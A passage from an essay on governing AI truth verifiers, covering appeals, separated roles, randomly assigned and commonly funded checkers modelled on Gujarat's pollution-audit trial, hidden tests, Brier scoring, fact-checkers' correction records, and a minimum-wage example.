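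Appeals correct only the mistakes that someone has a reason to contest. A developer whose chatbot is marked down for saying that bacteria cause ulcers may find it cheaper to change the chatbot than to appeal, so researchers such as Marshall should be able to appeal as well. Developers also won't contest verdicts that wrongly approve their chatbots' claims, so users and competitors would have to. Opening appeals to everyone invites frivolous ones, and a rich company could overwhelm the verifier's staff by contesting every verdict. A small deposit, which the verifier returns if the appeal has some merit, would discourage this without shutting out most individuals.

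Separating roles prevents a different kind of abuse. If one office writes the standard, judges claims and collects fines, it can write a vague rule, interpret it against whoever it dislikes and profit from the result. A safer arrangement is for a legislature or a public consultation to write the standard, for verifiers only to report what they find, and for a court or licensing body to decide the consequences. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) partly separates these roles for its own members. Two independent assessors and a governance body evaluate whether each organisation complies with its written code. Separation makes cases slower, lets each body blame the others, and achieves little if one minister appoints the people in all three.

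People should also be free to ignore the verifier in most fields. If certification is optional, a wrong verdict affects those who chose to rely on it, and others can use uncertified systems to show that it was wrong. The drawback is that many users will never look for a certificate.

That drawback is hardest to accept where a single falsehood can do serious harm before anyone corrects it, as with drug doses or instructions for emergency workers. A compulsory standard makes sense in those cases. It should cover errors that are both dangerous and easy to establish, such as a dose ten times too high, but not disputed theories about the causes of disease. The ulcer verdict also concerned medicine, so high stakes alone are a poor reason to enforce every medical verdict.

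### Who chooses and pays the checker

These rules do little good if the verifier wants to please the company it is checking. The best evidence on how to prevent that comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The auditors needed certification, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But the factories chose and paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when the researchers and the regulator changed this arrangement for two years.

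The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system. The other half got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than an honest audit would cost.
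3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were over it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

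| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were most likely to face severe penalties once the regulator had accurate reports.

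Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests it helped, but that comparison was not randomised. They also warned that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the people repeating the readings began colluding with the auditors.

The regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns auditors to factories, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits which factory.

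Gujarat's auditors were qualified, answered to a regulator and could lose their licences, but they still reported what the customers who chose and paid them wanted. An independent verification organisation hired by an AI developer would have the same conflict of interest. Paying verifiers from a fund that all developers contribute to, and assigning qualified verifiers at random, would remove much of that conflict.

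But someone would still control the fund and the list of qualified verifiers. Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings, but a government that wants flattering answers about itself could admit only friendly verifiers to the draw, and choosing among them at random would then be useless.

A truth verdict is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because the engineering colleges had instruments and a second verifier has only its own judgement. Paying verifiers for accuracy could therefore punish one who is right to disagree, just as paying auditors to match a consensus does. Their pay should depend instead on how accurately they judge claims whose answers someone has established in another way.

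### Testing and scoring a verifier

In Gujarat, the repeat visits were unannounced because an auditor who expects one will be careful that day. Tests of a verifier should be hidden for the same reason. Testers can mix claims with known answers into its ordinary work without revealing that these claims are tests or who made them.

Some of these claims should contain planted errors. A tester might take an accurate report, change a date or attribute a figure to the wrong study, and submit both versions. A verifier that rejects 90 of 100 altered claims and 8 of 100 unaltered ones would miss 10 percent of the errors and wrongly reject 8 percent of the accurate claims. Testers need both figures, since a verifier that rejected everything would catch every planted error. Natural mistakes are often subtler than planted ones, so these results will probably overstate the verifier's accuracy.

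Even when the speaker's name is hidden, a verifier can still tell which side a claim helps. Testers can check for political bias by writing pairs of equally accurate claims that favour opposite sides. For example, one claim might say that unemployment fell by 10 percent under the present government when it fell by 8 percent, and the other might exaggerate the previous government's record by the same amount. A verifier is biased if it repeatedly rates one side's exaggerations "roughly right" and the other's "false".

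Verifiers that give probabilities can also have a public score. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of claims, p is the probability the verifier gave to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In the next example, three verifiers judge the same four claims.

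| Outcome | Cautious verifier | Overconfident verifier | Verifier that always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| True | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| False | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| False | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.065 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overconfident verifier was right three times out of four, but because it was completely certain the one time it was wrong, it does no better than a verifier that has no information.

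When verifiers are scored by squared error, where lower is better, a verifier gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. If it thinks a claim is 70 percent likely to be true and reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 1.0, its expected score is 0.30. To stop verifiers from improving their scores by avoiding hard claims, the people who keep the record can score "undecided" as a report of 0.5.

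The record should show each verdict's date, so that nobody can revise a probability after the answer is known. It should also show scores by subject. Suppose a drug company buys three verdicts out of 1,000. Even if all three are completely wrong, they worsen the verifier's overall Brier score by at most 0.003, which nobody would notice. But they might stand out in a separate score for ulcer drugs.

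None of these tests would have exposed the ulcer mistake in 1983, because the testers would have believed it too. Their answer key would have listed stress and acid as the causes of ulcers, so a verifier that accepted Marshall's claim would have lost points. Tests can detect carelessness, overconfidence and favouritism, but correcting a mistake that nearly everyone shares still depends on dissenters and on the verifier's willingness to reopen old verdicts.

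### How fact-checkers correct their mistakes

It is easy to get a verifier to promise in writing to correct its mistakes. Members of the European network must correct every known mistake except typing and grammatical errors, and explain the circumstances of any substantial one. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined how the network's 62 members did this between January 2024 and mid-October 2025.

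All but one of the network's members had published a corrections policy, and 58 let readers request a correction. But 19 organisations published no corrections over 21 months. The other members whose records were accessible published 490 in total, and most of the network issued fewer than one correction per hundred fact-checks.

In a random sample of 299 corrections, more than half were factual updates that left the conclusion unchanged, and another fifth fixed spelling or style. Only 18.7 percent changed the verdict or the method behind it. If the sample is representative, the whole network published about 90 such corrections, or one and a half per member.

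These figures don't measure how many mistakes the fact-checkers made. A member with no corrections may be very accurate, or it may ignore complaints. The number of fact-checks an organisation published explained only about 2 percent of the variation in correction rates. Brautović and colleagues suggest that differences in transparency, resources and newsroom culture may explain more.

The notes were often uninformative. In 37.5 percent of cases, they gave no cause for the error or update, and only about a third identified who was responsible. Fewer than half gave both the wrong and the right information, so a reader who remembered the original would often have had to work out what had changed.

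Brautović and colleagues recommend a standard correction note with the date, the type of error, the party responsible and a short explanation. They would keep serious corrections separate from minor ones, so that a reversed verdict doesn't get lost among spelling corrections. An AI verifier would also need to send its corrections to every developer who had trained a system on the old verdict. Otherwise those systems could keep repeating a mistake that the verifier had already corrected.

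The study also suggests that hidden tests could help estimate how many of a verifier's mistakes go uncorrected. If testers find that 3 percent of a verifier's verdicts are wrong and it issues 10,000 a year, it probably makes about 300 mistakes. If it publishes only 20 corrections, most of its mistakes remain uncorrected. A low correction rate is reassuring only if an independent test also finds few errors.

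### Questions and interpretations instead of verdicts

Some methods leave part of the judging to the reader. After floods hit the Spanish region of Valencia in 2024, a conspiracy theory spread about hidden deaths in a flooded underground car park. The fact-checking organisation Maldita.es found that such stories can outlast corrections of their individual claims. *Narrative monitoring and argument-checking* (Ramos, Jiménez-Cruz and Hernández-Escayola, 2026) describes the organisation's response, the "argument-check". *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) summarises the method as a change from asking whether something is true to asking how it *can* be true.

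In the car park story, one might ask how many rescue workers would have had to keep the secret, and why the families of so many dead people had not reported them missing. Readers can consider these questions without trusting Maldita, and can apply them to the next story about a cover-up. Such questions are useful when a verifier can't prove a negative, or when readers would reject its verdict.

But good questions can also mislead. In 1983, an argument-check of Marshall's theory would surely have asked how bacteria could survive in stomach acid. The bacteria produce an enzyme that neutralises the acid around them, but most doctors thought bacteria couldn't survive there, and most readers would have found the question decisive. Whoever chooses the questions still has much influence over the answer, so an argument-check should also include the best reply the claim's supporters can find.

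Asmolov, who studied fact-checking by the Russian state, goes further and proposes that AI systems show several interpretations of a contested event. They would separate verifiable claims, disputed interpretations and the assumptions behind those interpretations into three layers. They might also simulate a debate between recognisable viewpoints. He points to existing projects such as Polis, which maps where people agree and disagree, but warns that sorting every view into left, centre and right could deepen divisions.

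The usual objection to showing both sides is that it creates false balance. If a chatbot gives equal space to the view that vaccines cause autism and the view that they don't, readers may conclude that scientists are evenly split, even when every sentence is accurate.

Asmolov replies that competing interpretations are not all equally valid and that evidence still matters. In his scheme, "vaccines cause autism" counts as a verifiable claim, so the system can say that large studies have found no link, while how much pressure a government should put on parents to vaccinate their children counts as a matter of interpretation. A system can reduce false balance further by saying how many specialists hold each view and how strong their evidence is, instead of giving every view equal space.

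This answers the objection for subjects that people can sort into layers. But someone has to sort them, and a captured verifier could move an established atrocity from "verifiable" to "disputed". Decisions about the layers therefore need published reasons and a right of appeal, just as verdicts do. Asmolov calls the approach exploratory and largely untested, and readers may skip the layers and look for the view they already hold.

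### A claim about minimum wages

Evans and colleagues contrast two answers to the disputed question of whether minimum wages lead to job losses. The confident answer is "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment." In the caveated answer, the system says that minimum wage laws "do not seem to substantially reduce employment" in most places that have them, and adds that many people disagree with its reading of the evidence.

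Suppose two chatbots give these answers, and someone challenges both. The evaluators first have to settle what the answers mean. The effect could depend on how high the wage is compared with local pay, whether one counts jobs or hours, and whether one looks at all workers or only teenagers. The confident answer seems to cover every case, so a single clear counterexample would refute it, while the caveated answer allows for exceptions.

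The evaluators then separate what they can check from what they can't. They can check what particular studies found and what economists have said in surveys. People disagree about how to interpret the combined evidence, partly because they start from different assumptions. For example, textbook theory predicts that a higher minimum wage will reduce employment in a labour market with many competing employers. If a few employers dominate local hiring and keep wages low, it predicts that a moderate increase may not reduce it.

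| Rule | Confident version | Caveated version |
|---|---|---|
| Graded verdict | Undecided on the economics, but overconfident | Undecided on the economics, with acceptable wording |
| Published evidence | The main studies on both sides, and why they don't justify such certainty | The same studies, and why the caveat is accurate |
| Consequence | A mark against the system's optional certificate | None |
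| Possible appeal | The developer shows that the user had asked about one small, well-studied increase | A critic argues that the answer understates the disagreement |
| Re-examination | Strong new evidence could justify the confident wording, and the verifier would remove the mark | Strong evidence of job losses could make even this wording misleading |

The verifier marks the wording rather than the opinion, so "A high minimum wage destroys jobs" should get the same mark. Testers can check this by submitting both sentences. If the verifier objects to only one, it is taking sides in the dispute. Both chatbots can keep their opinions, and the first can avoid another mark by adding an honest caveat or specifying which wage increase it means.

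The rules on independence matter because both sides have money at stake. A restaurant chain and a trade union might each deploy a chatbot that gives the answer it prefers, and each would like to choose its own verifier. A random draw and a common fund prevent this. The body that wrote the definition of "overconfident" does not judge either chatbot, and the evaluators do not decide what happens to the certificates.

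A Brier score is of limited use for judging a general claim, such as that raising the minimum wage reduces employment, because no future event will settle it. Evaluators can be scored on narrower claims, such as whether restaurant employment in a particular city will be lower a year after a minimum wage increase. Even if employment does fall, the increase might not be the cause.

A user who wanted a plain yes or no will find this unsatisfying. Evans and colleagues compare a system that makes only checkable statements to a knowledgeable journalist whom the user can question further. The user might ask what happened in cities like her own, or what the best study on the other side found. She will also have to decide for herself whether higher pay for most low-paid workers would be worth some lost jobs. No verifier should rate her answer, because it isn't a factual claim.

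### Signs that a verifier is becoming an arbiter

A verifier can formally keep all of these rules while people gradually lose the ability to challenge it. Outsiders should be able to see some of the changes.

Several warning signs can appear in the verifier's own records. "Undecided" verdicts may become rare although the questions are no easier. Successful appeals and corrections may become less common while hidden tests find as many mistakes as before. The verifier may start to cite its earlier verdicts instead of outside evidence in its published reasons, so that a critic who follows the references never reaches a measurement or a document. If the remaining mistakes mostly help one party, company or ministry, the verifier may already be captured.

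Changes in a verifier's powers are another sign that it is becoming an arbiter of truth. A certificate that began as optional may become a condition for selling to schools, getting insurance or appearing in search results. An office that judged only AI systems may begin to judge what people post. Governments may let the verifier write its own standards or impose its own penalties, usually because this is quicker. Each step can look reasonable, and the verifier can come to decide what is true without anyone announcing it.

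The behaviour of developers and critics is probably the most informative sign. When specialists openly disagree about a question but every certified chatbot gives the same confident answer, developers have presumably learned which answer is safe. Developers may also make their chatbots avoid the subject. Researchers who think a verdict is wrong may stop appealing because it costs too much or never works.
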